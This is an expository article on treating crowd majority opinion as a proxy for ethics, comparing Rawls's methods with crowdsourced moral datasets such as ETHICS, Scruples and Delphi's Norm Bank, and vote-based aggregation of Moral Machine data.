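# Majority opinion as a proxy for ethics, and how far lay people and ethicists agree

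## Asking people what is right instead of deriving principles

Researchers who need to know whether an act is right or wrong sometimes ask many people and record the most common answer, using majority opinion as a proxy for ethics. Many recent collections of such answers exist to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the practice depends on how much ordinary people's judgements reveal about right and wrong, which is an older question in moral philosophy. One defence of the practice is that lay people, who have no professional training in ethics, often reach the same verdicts as ethicists.

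A man's sister has spent a month painting his portrait. The picture is bad, but when she asks what he thinks, he tells her it is lovely. Someone who derives verdicts from principles would judge him by applying a general rule. If the rule is that lying is wrong, he did wrong, and his sister's pleasure doesn't matter. If the rule is to maximize happiness, her pleasure counts, but so does the chance that she will enter the picture in a competition or stop trusting his praise, and the answer could go either way. Much of the argument will therefore be about which rule to choose.

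Instead of deriving principles, a pollster can describe a case in a sentence or two, ask a thousand people whether the act is acceptable, and count their answers. If the case involves a lie, and 720 people call it acceptable while 280 call it wrong, the pollster records "acceptable" as the majority label, the single answer used for that case. The pollster doesn't have to explain why the lie is acceptable.

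### Two distinctions that come apart

The figure of 720 belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right or wrong. Whether the man acted rightly is a question for normative ethics, the study of what is right or wrong. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) applies the first term to public opinion about AI and urges normative writers to use data on that opinion in their arguments, particularly about "responsibility gaps", where an automated system does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. A researcher who treats the majority label as the correct answer goes further and substitutes the descriptive finding for a normative one.

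A top-down method starts with principles and derives verdicts on cases, while a bottom-up method starts with verdicts and looks for the pattern in them. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe their AI system Delphi, which predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States, as bottom-up. Their examples of top-down guidance include the Golden Rule, the Hippocratic Oath and Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which permits people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

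Jiang and colleagues also pair "bottom-up" with "descriptive" and "top-down" with "prescriptive", but these don't always go together. A psychologist who uses Kant's principle to predict what people will say works top-down on a descriptive question. The political philosopher John Rawls, whom they claim as a forerunner, worked bottom-up with a normative aim, starting from cases to find principles that deserve acceptance.

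### Why the Delphi researchers start from cases

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. One is that rules are hard to apply in context. People can work out what an abstract rule requires in a given situation, but machines struggle to do so, especially when norms conflict and have no set ranking. In the portrait case, for example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting the people one loves. Small details can also change the judgment. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that Delphi classed mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. The researchers see a parallel in the history of AI, where attempts to write down the rules of intelligence in logical form proved brittle and systems that learn from large numbers of examples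 succeeded.

This is an engineering reason to train machines on examples. How strong it is depends on how badly machines handle stated rules, which may change from one generation of systems to the next. It doesn't give human ethicists a reason to work from examples, since by the researchers' own account people can apply a principle to a situation.

The other reason to ask people is to limit the influence of the researchers' own values. Anyone who builds a system top-down must decide which principles are worth considering, which is already a moral decision. Collecting many people's views on simple, familiar situations leaves less for the researchers to decide. Jiang and colleagues concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. This is a substantial concession, because researchers still pick the situations, word them, fix the possible answers and recruit the respondents. For example, they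 have to choose between "he lied to his sister" and "he spared his sister's feelings", which describe the same act. Arguably, the poll's advantage is that another team can repeat it with the other wording and see whether the answer changes.

### Rawls's decision procedure of 1951

Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, in which Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which of several competing interests should prevail. His model was inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. Students of induction look at the ways of weighing evidence that careful investigators accept and try to formulate the criteria behind them. Rawls proposed to study moral decisions the same way, by identifying people who judge well, selecting the judgements they make under good conditions, finding principles that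 reproduce those judgements, and then testing the principles.

Four conditions define a competent judge:

- The judge has at least normal intelligence. Rawls warned against setting this bar high, because he took moral insight to belong to ordinary people as much as to brilliant ones.
- The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world and about the consequences of common actions, and also knows the particular facts of the case.
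- The judge is reasonable, which means following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying willing to reconsider, and trying to know and allow for his or her own prejudices.
- The judge has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or from careful imagination, and weighs each of them as if it were his or her own.

Rawls deliberately left the judge's verdicts out of this list. If accepting certain principles made someone competent, it would be circular to count the agreement of competent people as support for those principles. He also refused to tie competence to race, class or institution, and regarded any such group's claim to a monopoly on moral truth as a mark of ideology.

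Seven more conditions apply to the judgement itself. The table compares them with an unfiltered online poll, which anyone can answer and whose organisers keep every reply.

| Rawls's condition | Does an unfiltered online poll satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The judge suffers no foreseeable consequences for deciding either way | Usually, since respondents answer anonymously |
| The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision | Usually, since the people in the case are strangers or inventions |
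| The case contains an actual conflict of interests; hypothetical cases do not count | No, if respondents judge an invented description |
| Careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and all concerned have a fair chance to state their side | No; a sentence or two supplies all the facts, and nobody speaks for the sister |
| The judge feels certain of the judgement | Unknown, unless the poll asks about confidence |
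| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way | Unknown after a single poll |
| The judge does not reach the decision by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Probably, for most respondents |

Rawls hoped to construct what he called an explication from the judgements that pass. This is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases to reach the same verdict on each one. Unlike a psychological study, an explication does not explain what caused the judgements.

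The principles must then pass four tests. They have to fit the considered judgements of competent judges over a wide range of cases. Competent judges have to be able to accept them after free discussion. The principles also have to help with cases that remain in dispute, such as the problem of punishment. Finally, when a principle conflicts with some of the judgements, people have to come to feel that those judgements were mistaken. Rawls's example is blame for character traits that a person could not have changed by choosing to. People often blame others for such traits, then withdraw the blame when someone points out the rule against it.

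### Where an online crowd falls short of the 1951 conditions

Jiang and colleagues summarise the procedure as presenting people with a variety of moral scenarios and looking for common patterns in their answers. This summary leaves out most of the filter on whose answers count. In an open poll, nobody checks whether respondents are well informed, consider the other side or try to imagine the interests at stake. Sympathetic knowledge is a particular problem when respondents resemble each other, and the researchers describe the people who provided Delphi's data as mainly educated, white crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States.

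Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because he wanted judgements on problems that people know from their own lives and have had a chance to think about. A question about a portrait and a sister's feelings comes fairly close to this, even when the sister is invented. The dilemmas of the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, are much further away. The site's creators acknowledge in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that the scenarios leave out uncertainty about outcomes and that the visitors are a self-selected group of internet users curious about the technology.

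Counting votes also departs from Rawls's method. If competent judges divide evenly into those for an action, those against it and those undecided, then on his account there is no considered judgement and the case drops out. He gave no figure for how much agreement is enough, and asked only that a judgement be stable "by and large". A split of 720 to 280 over the portrait would at least raise the question of whether to set the case aside, but the majority label doesn't show the split. A machine that learns to reproduce the labels is also not an explication, because Rawls required principles that an average competent person can understand in ordinary language, and can therefore discuss and reject.

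Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out across many people and many cases, which favours asking a crowd, since it offers far more of both than a philosopher working alone. Jiang and colleagues point to research in experimental philosophy that found intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups, which bears on the stability condition. Researchers can also partly filter responses by asking how confident respondents are, testing whether they understood the case, or showing them arguments from both sides. Filtering has its own risks, however. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, criticises Rawls's procedure for producing a more doctrinaire outcome than its promise of objectivity should have allowed.

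### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) compares moral theory with the study of grammar. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one without being able to state the rules, and the rules may be far more complicated than anything they learned at school. Rawls again starts from considered judgements, but his list of exclusions is shorter and covers judgements people make hesitantly, in fear, or with something to gain. He adds that a person who meets an appealing account of their own sense of justice may well change some judgements to fit it. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after weighing the rival accounts and either revising their judgements or holding to them.

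In the portrait case, someone might believe both that lying is always wrong and that the brother did nothing wrong. These beliefs conflict, so the person has to adjust one of them. They could keep the judgement about the brother and soften the principle to "lying is wrong unless it spares someone pain". But that principle would also approve of a doctor who conceals a grave diagnosis to spare a patient pain, which the person cannot accept. A third version, perhaps that lying is wrong when it deprives people of something they need to know, fits both cases. If the sister enters her competition, however, she may need to know the truth about her portrait, and the principle would then count against the brother's lie. This kind of reflection can change the principle, the verdict or both.

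The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and distinguishes two forms. The narrow form matches principles to the judgements a person already holds, with only minor corrections. The wide form, which Rawls favoured, also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them and relevant background theories, and may overturn a person's outlook altogether. The entry also reports disagreement about which judgements can be used as inputs. On a permissive view, illustrated with David Lewis, all intuitions are opinions and any of them can be used. A crowd's unfiltered opinions would then be an acceptable starting point, provided that somebody reflected on them afterwards.

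Jiang and colleagues read Rawls as starting with a bottom-up method and later adding top-down principles to correct shared prejudice. The change was less sharp than that, since the last of his 1951 tests already allowed a principle to override a judgement. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) still finds significant differences between Rawls's earlier and later accounts, and warns against treating reflective equilibrium as a uniform notion even within Rawls's own writings.

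Rawls's two methods differ in whose judgements count, which matters to anyone who wants to use polls. In the 1951 article, he relies on a whole class of competent judges. In the book, he writes that for his purposes only the views of the reader and the author count, and that other people's opinions serve to help those two clear their heads. The later method therefore supports polling less than the earlier one does. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this, and present Delphi as a foundation for reflective equilibrium that still leaves work to be done.

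### Who counts as an ethicist

A comparison of lay people and ethicists also depends on how the study picks its ethicists. Someone with a doctorate in philosophy has been trained in argument, but may have written about logic and never about a practical moral problem. An author in bioethics has published on moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and may have trained as a physician or a lawyer. Members of an ethics committee review research proposals or difficult hospital cases, and some are chosen because they come from outside the field. A newspaper ethics columnist is chosen by an editor and doesn't have to pass an examination, but probably spends more time than the others on questions like the one about the portrait.

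Each of these criteria can therefore include people who do not study or practise ethics professionally, or exclude people who do, and a finding about one group may not hold for another. Official bodies also mix ethicists with other experts. According to Behavioral Scientist, the German commission that drew up ethical guidelines for automated vehicles consisted of experts in ethics, technology and law, so its verdicts are only partly those of ethicists.

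Rawls's class of competent judges is not the same as any of these groups. His 1951 article requires no special training, and many lay people would qualify. Rawls had to exclude the judgements of an ethicist who applies a favourite theory to every case, because those judgements could not independently test that theory. Researchers who ask ethicists for verdicts may want such trained, theory-guided answers, but they should not then cite Rawls as grounds for treating the results as authoritative.

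### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a panel of ethicists also considers the portrait, and most of them find the lie acceptable. Their agreement with lay people could support three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim that lay people and ethicists often give the same verdicts belongs to descriptive ethics, and researchers can test it by putting the same cases to both groups and counting the matches. They can learn almost nothing from a single case, and the result will depend on which cases they choose.

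Agreement between lay people and ethicists is evidence that their verdicts are right only if there is some reason to believe that ethicists judge well and that the two groups did not simply absorb the same opinion from the same surroundings. According to Big Think, critics of crowdsourced morality object that the answer that wins a poll may be merely popular.

The remaining claim is that majority data is good enough for a given job. Whether that is true depends on what decisions the job involves, how serious a mistake would be and what the alternatives are. It can be true even when the other two claims are false. A government that wants to know how the public will react to a rule on driverless cars needs the public's opinion, whether or not ethicists share it and whether or not it is correct. The Moral Machine's creators propose a use of this kind in Behavioral Scientist, while rejecting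 the idea that whatever is popular is right. Majority data can also be inadequate for a job even when lay people and ethicists mostly agree. If they agreed on nine cases out of ten, a hospital that wanted help only with the tenth would gain little from the data.

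## How crowd judgements become data

The people who build large collections of moral judgements choose the wording, the available answers and the respondents, and they also decide which results to keep. They make these choices in different ways.

### From a worker's sentence to a stored label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing how well language models predict common moral judgements. Its commonsense morality section includes about 10,000 short cases written by Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, who first had to pass a qualification test.

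Each writer had to produce two first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. The two had to be worded similarly so that a model could not succeed just by recognising the topic. For example, a writer might pair "I told my sister her painting was lovely so that she would feel proud" with "I told my sister her painting was lovely so that she would embarrass herself".

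Five other workers then label each scenario, and the researchers discard it unless at least four of them agree. The dataset stores only the text and the agreed label, so later users can't tell a unanimous vote from a four-to-one vote.

Much of the selection happens before this vote. Writers invent each case to fit a verdict, which favours cases with obvious verdicts, and the researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The answer options also matter, because "not clearly wrong" covers admirable, acceptable and doubtful acts. A worker who cannot decide whether the lie about the portrait is wrong therefore has to put it in the same class as feeding a cat.

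About 11,000 longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users answer in comments and vote for the comments they like. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the votes behind each verdict and kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them went the same way. They also removed highly political or sexual stories. A separate set of about 1,000 stories, on which users split roughly evenly, tests whether a model can recognise a contested case. Models from 2020 did this poorly, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

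The other parts of ETHICS are named after ideas from moral philosophy, such as justice, virtue and utilitarianism, but their labels also come from crowdworkers. In the justice part, for example, workers judged whether an ordinary person could reasonably give a certain excuse for treating someone differently. A model scores well on this part by matching lay people's sense of what is reasonable, and ethicists' judgements don't affect the score.

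### What a four-out-of-five rule keeps

Suppose the public would split 60 to 40 on a case, and the researchers draw five judges at random who answer independently. The case enters the dataset only when at least four of them agree, which happens with the majority's answer about 34% of the time and with the minority's answer almost 9% of the time. The rule therefore keeps about 42% of such cases, and about a fifth of those carry a label that most people would reject.

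If *p* is the share of the public that gives the majority's answer, the chance of storing that answer is *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*). Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* gives the chance of storing the minority's answer, and the sum of the two is the chance that the case is kept.

| How the public splits | Share of cases kept | Share of kept cases with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 98% | Under 0.01% |
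| 80 to 20 | 74% | 1% |
| 72 to 28 (the portrait) | 59% | 4% |
| 60 to 40 | 42% | 21% |
| 50 to 50 | 38% | There is no minority |

Filtered data therefore overstates consensus. If half the cases in a pool split 95 to 5 and the other half split 60 to 40, the 60-to-40 cases make up only about 30% of what remains after filtering. Those that remain also look more settled than they are, because on average 84% of their five judges agree, and the single label does not record even the remaining dissent.

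These figures depend on how the rule works and on who the judges are. Hendrycks and colleagues may have required the four workers to agree with the writer and with each other. In that case, if the writer is also a random member of the public, about 24% of the 60-to-40 cases are kept, and about 15% of those are labelled with the minority's answer. Crowdworkers are not a random sample of the public. If 90% of workers would give an answer that only 60% of the public would give, the rule keeps 92% of such cases, and the data contain no sign that the public is divided.

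The rule is reasonable because some disagreement comes from careless reading, and a case that workers understand in different ways makes a poor test. The researchers wanted clear examples and state that theirs are not moral dilemmas. But the lack of dispute in the finished dataset should not be taken as evidence of how much people agree about ethics.

The 95% rule for Reddit stories is much stricter. With 100 independent voters, it would almost never accept a case on which the wider population splits 60 to 40, and it would reject nearly four in ten cases on which the population splits 95 to 5. But Reddit users can see earlier comments before they vote, so their votes are not independent and an early lead may grow.

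Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each of the short test cases. The majority answer in India matched the stored label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. Because these cases had all passed the filter already, the result is weak evidence about how far the two groups would agree on contested ones.

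### Scruples, which keeps the split

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) used the same Reddit forum for *SCRUPLES* but recorded the disagreement among commenters. They collected 626,714 judgements on 32,766 anecdotes, all from November 2018 to April 2019. Commenters choose among five verdicts: the anecdote's author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information.

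In one anecdote, an insurance salesperson knocks at the author's door. The author says "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson can speak, then closes the door. A friend later tells the author this was rude. Software searches the comments for verdicts, counting only direct replies to the story, which makes it less likely that commenters are echoing each other. It finds seven verdicts, all against the salesperson. The record stores the story, the count for each of the five possible verdicts, and the most common verdict as the label.

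The seven judges chose themselves by commenting, and the salesperson never gave his side. In a sample of the data, 54% of verdicts blame the other person and 30% blame the author. Part of this difference may arise because authors tell their own stories.

Lourie and colleagues kept the counts because they regard disagreement as a fact about moral life that a model should learn. When a model assigns a 50% probability to "the author is in the wrong", this could reflect either uncertainty about what the community thinks or a confident prediction that it is evenly divided. Ordinary training on majority labels does not distinguish the two. The researchers instead trained models on the full counts, and some of these models estimate a range of possible splits for each story. Most of the models trained on full counts predicted the spread of verdicts better than those trained only on the majority label.

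The stored splits are still rough, because half of the anecdotes have eight judgements or fewer. If a community divides 60 to 40 between two answers, eight random members will tie 23% of the time and favour the minority's answer 17% of the time. Lourie and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew exactly how the community would divide on every anecdote would score only about 0.71 out of 1 at predicting the labels, on a measure that weights the five answers equally. With Scruples, however, users can see when a label rests on a vote of five to three and decide how much to trust it.

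A second part of the collection has 10,000 pairs of actions. For each pair, five paid workers picked the less ethical action. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers picked the remark in the library. Because they had to choose one of the two, their unanimous vote doesn't show that any of them thought the remark was wrong. The researchers had also vetted the workers with a method that rates people as more reliable when they agree with others. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove thoughtful ones with unusual views.

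### Where Delphi's 1.7 million judgements come from

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they describe as 1.7 million human moral judgements. They assembled it from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million entries come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social rules, and 144,000 from Moral Stories, which pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives. Another 28,000 come from Social Bias Frames, a set of online posts that workers had checked for offensiveness, and 21,000 from the short commonsense cases in ETHICS.

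The total counts training examples rather than individual human judgements, and one person's answer can appear several times, in words that person never used. One rule in Social Chemistry, for example, is that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, which would count in favour of the brother's lie. Software generates the opposite statement, that it is rude to protect the feelings of others, and the Norm Bank includes both, the first for Delphi to accept and the second for it to reject. Other templates turn statements into questions, combine actions with background details, or vary the punctuation and spelling. Where a source recorded only a verdict such as "wrong", the researchers chose a suitable phrase from a list they had written.

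Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to these mostly educated, white US workers, and took the description of them from the original papers. Some sources have no such description. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) write in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that nothing is known about the annotators of ETHICS except that they worked on Mechanical Turk. They add that American workers there tend to be younger, poorer, better educated and more liberal than the US population, and are more often white.

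The researchers built Delphi by taking a language model already trained to answer commonsense questions and training it further on the Norm Bank. If a user enters an action, Delphi classes it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the person) and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". A user can also enter a moral statement, which Delphi accepts or rejects.

### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers match crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time on examples held back from training. They chose 1,000 of these examples at random, showed Delphi's answer on each to three crowdworkers, and counted the answer as correct if at least two found it plausible.

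This is a test of how well Delphi predicts opinion. If most crowdworkers shared a prejudice, a system would score 100% by reproducing it and lose marks for giving the right answer. The raters came from the same website as many of the people who had supplied the labels, so they could not be expected to catch mistakes that workers there commonly make. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements, and they say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's daily moral decisions, although they tried it on narrower tasks such as detecting hate speech.

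The figure needs some care even as a measure of prediction. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, which suggests that many of the test questions are easy or closely resemble each other. The researchers also wrote a harder test of 259 situations to see whether Delphi adjusts to context. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Whenever an added detail made human judges more or less favourable, Delphi's answers shifted in the same direction. The shifts matched in both direction and size 74.5% of the time.

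The comparison with other language models is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 79.5% without seeing any examples from the Norm Bank, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 79.4%. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples but 82.8%, higher than GPT-4, after seeing some in its instructions. Much of Delphi's lead may therefore come from practice with this kind of question, since it had far more than the other models. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach morality to AI systems explicitly, but several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4, and its score doesn't show what they can do.

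### Human rights, local customs and two remedies

To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues needed a standard that did not come from the crowd. They took 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and combined each with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so they counted any disagreement as a failure.

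Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105 of them. The failure rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by social and economic status, where the failures included statements about poor and homeless people. Delphi had no failures for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

Failures also fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Someone could reject "Homeless people have the right to own property" as a description of how society treats homeless people, yet still believe that they ought to have the right. This ambiguity may explain some of the 1.3%, though a few failures remained after the change, including some about homeless people and people from North Korea.

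Delphi's accuracy on customs outside the United States was uneven. It correctly classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classed eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. More labels from the same workers would probably not fix this, because the error reflects the limits of what those workers know.

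The researchers' first remedy was to add data. They selected 78,131 questions that visitors had put to Delphi's public website, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality, and asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. At least three people judged each question. The retrained system, Delphi+, failed on 0.7% of the human rights statements, or 0.1% when they were worded with "should". The researchers present this method as an approximation to guidance from principles, because they chose the questions with social justice in mind. But the answers still came from a crowd, so the method can only correct prejudices that the crowd rejects when asked about them directly.

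The second remedy adds explicit moral rules. Some of Delphi's mistakes are ones that people rarely make, particularly when a question attaches a good purpose to a terrible act, as in "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The hybrid system handles such a question in steps:

1. It splits the sentence into parts, here the genocide and the jobs, and generates paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part and each paraphrase.
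3. Another model infers likely causes and effects of the act, and the system uses these to apply rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
4. It marks which verdicts contradict each other, searches for a large set of verdicts with as few contradictions as possible, and takes the majority verdict within that set.

In the search, Delphi's verdict on the whole act has three times the weight of a rule's verdict, and the rules have no veto. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public website, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Crowdworkers supplied the answers counted as correct in both tests, with five people voting on each difficult question. The 2-point loss therefore shows only that the rules moved some answers away from the crowd's. This kind of test cannot show whether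 those answers became better or worse. A more certain benefit is that a user can see which rule or verdict led to the result and change it.

### Which moral theory Delphi's answers resemble

Fraser and colleagues tested an early public version of Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists normally give to people. One measures sympathy for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Its two parts cover whether everyone's welfare matters equally and whether it is acceptable to harm somebody for the greater good.

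Delphi's answers agreed with every item on equal welfare and with none on harming people for the greater good. The second result is closer to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. On other questionnaires, its answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Fraser and colleagues conclude that this outlook resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. This resemblance fits what they know about the workers, but the link is indirect because it relies on general surveys of Mechanical Turk and of American moral attitudes.

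The resemblance to a theory is also incomplete. When asked about a runaway streetcar that will kill five workers, Delphi approved of pulling a switch so that the streetcar kills one man instead, but rejected pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it. It agreed that an act that follows the scriptures can never be wrong, yet mostly disagreed when the question mentioned religious tradition. Some of these results may depend on wording, since the researchers had to rephrase questions meant for people.

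Some of Delphi's answers also departed from lay opinion. Fraser and colleagues tested it on 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man covering his chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. People in an earlier study had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi classed 11 of the 16 as wrong. This may be because the Norm Bank deliberately mixes manners with morals. A high score on held-out Norm Bank examples did not guarantee that Delphi would predict people's opinions well on other kinds of question.

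A single answer to a moral question can leave out widespread disagreement, as Delphi's responses on abortion did. An early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. The poll concerned the law, and moral opinion may divide differently, but either answer would misrepresent a very large number of people.

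### How a change of question changes the answer

The effect of adding "should" to the human rights statements raises the question of how much wording changes human answers. Chen and Xie (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Target Problem* with 1,002 US adults, recruited to approximate the country's population by sex, age and ethnicity. Everyone read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

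Each participant read one of four versions. In three of them, a repairman, a repair robot, or a repair robot programmed by the company's engineers could divert the train. The fourth also had a programmed robot, but the questions were about how the engineers should program it. Participants said whether it was permissible to divert the train, or to program the robot to divert it, and whether the repairman, robot or engineers should do so.

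| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much as they judged the repairman until the story mentioned that engineers had programmed it. Approval then fell by about 9 points on permissibility and by about 10 on what the robot should do. Both drops are statistically significant, as is the 13-point drop between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do. Several other contrasts fall just short of significance, including the one between the robot and the engineers on permissibility, and none of the differences from the repairman on the "should" question is significant. There is good evidence that mentioning the engineers has some effect, but the size of the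 effect is uncertain, and the evidence comes from a single artificial dilemma in one country.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic choice into a standing policy, and people may judge a policy more strictly than a decision made under pressure. People may also object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Either way, the participants were responding to a morally relevant difference between the versions, so researchers could not remove the effect with neutral wording.

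The choice of verb also matters. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen. Chen and Xie think these people may see the sacrifice as the best available outcome but also as violating a prohibition. A dataset that stores only one of the two answers would record them as simply supporting or opposing the diversion.

A majority label would hide all these shifts, because most participants approved in every version. The shifts would affect the results of a four-out-of-five filter, though not by design. If the judges were chosen at random, the filter would keep the question about the repairman's permission about 58% of the time and the question about the programmed robot's about 44% of the time. Among the kept cases, the share with the minority's answer would be about 5% for the first question and about 17% for the second.

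The short commonsense cases in ETHICS and the anecdotes in Scruples describe what people do. A developer who uses their labels to decide how a robot should behave is relying on judgements about human actions, but the public may judge the developer's decision more strictly than the actions of the people in those cases.

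## How many opinions are combined into one answer

When 720 people call the lie about the portrait acceptable and 280 call it wrong, researchers can combine the answers in three ways. They can store the majority label, "acceptable". They can estimate how much weight each person gives to honesty and to the sister's feelings, average those weights, and use the averages to judge this case and others like it. Or they can keep the distribution of answers, 72% to 28%. ETHICS stores majority labels after applying its four-out-of-five filter, and Scruples keeps the counts. The best-known attempt at averaging uses data from the Moral Machine.

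### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars with failed brakes, went online in June 2016. A visitor sees 13 dilemmas and chooses in each one which of two groups the car should spare. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Software fills the groups from 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete and a dog. Two dilemmas contrast the groups on each of six attributes (age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species), and the remaining one mixes characters at random. The site never lets the visitor save both groups, for example by slowing down in time, because its designers wanted every choice to be hard.

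By the time Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), they had collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, about 2.3 million people took part, and the comparison between countries covered the 130 with at least 100 responses.

Three preferences were much stronger than the rest: sparing more lives over fewer, humans over animals, and the young over the old (although Germany's expert guidelines forbid choosing by age). Most countries lean the same way on these questions but differ in how strongly. The countries fall into three clusters: a Western one that includes most English-speaking, Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant countries, an Eastern one with most Islamic, Confucian and South Asian countries, and a Southern one with Latin America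 and former French colonies. Some of the differences are related to institutions; for example, people in countries with a stronger rule of law have a stronger preference for sparing those who cross legally.

All of this is descriptive ethics. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, but that he and two of his co-authors also helped write a proposal to automate decisions with the data.

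### One set of weights from 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed combining people's opinions by vote in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which they presented at a conference in 2018. They argue that a machine can act on these combined opinions even though ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without settling them. The system is a last resort for cases where a self-driving car has no technical way to avoid harm and the law doesn't decide the matter.

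The data consist of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 voters, and the system uses them in four steps:

1. Voters choose between pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, covering whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and the total.
2. For each voter *i*, software estimates a weight vector *w*ᵢ, which has one weight for each feature. The voter's score for an outcome *x* is *w*ᵢ·*x*, the sum of the features after multiplying each by its weight. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable, allowing for some randomness in the answers.
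3. The system averages the weights of all *N* voters: *w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)/*N*, where *w*ₙ is the last voter's vector.
4. In a new dilemma, the car chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* when *w*·(*x* − *y*) is positive. If there are more than two outcomes, it chooses the one with the highest score.

The averaging takes place in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

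Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once step 3 has averaged the voters' models into one. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the option with the highest average score. But the proof starts from the averaged model, so it doesn't show that averaging represents the voters well.

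They tested the averaging step separately on 3,000 dilemmas, comparing the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. They estimated the count by sampling from the individual voters' models. The two choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show that averaging rarely changes the choice, but they don't show that the individual models are accurate, let alone that the choices are right.

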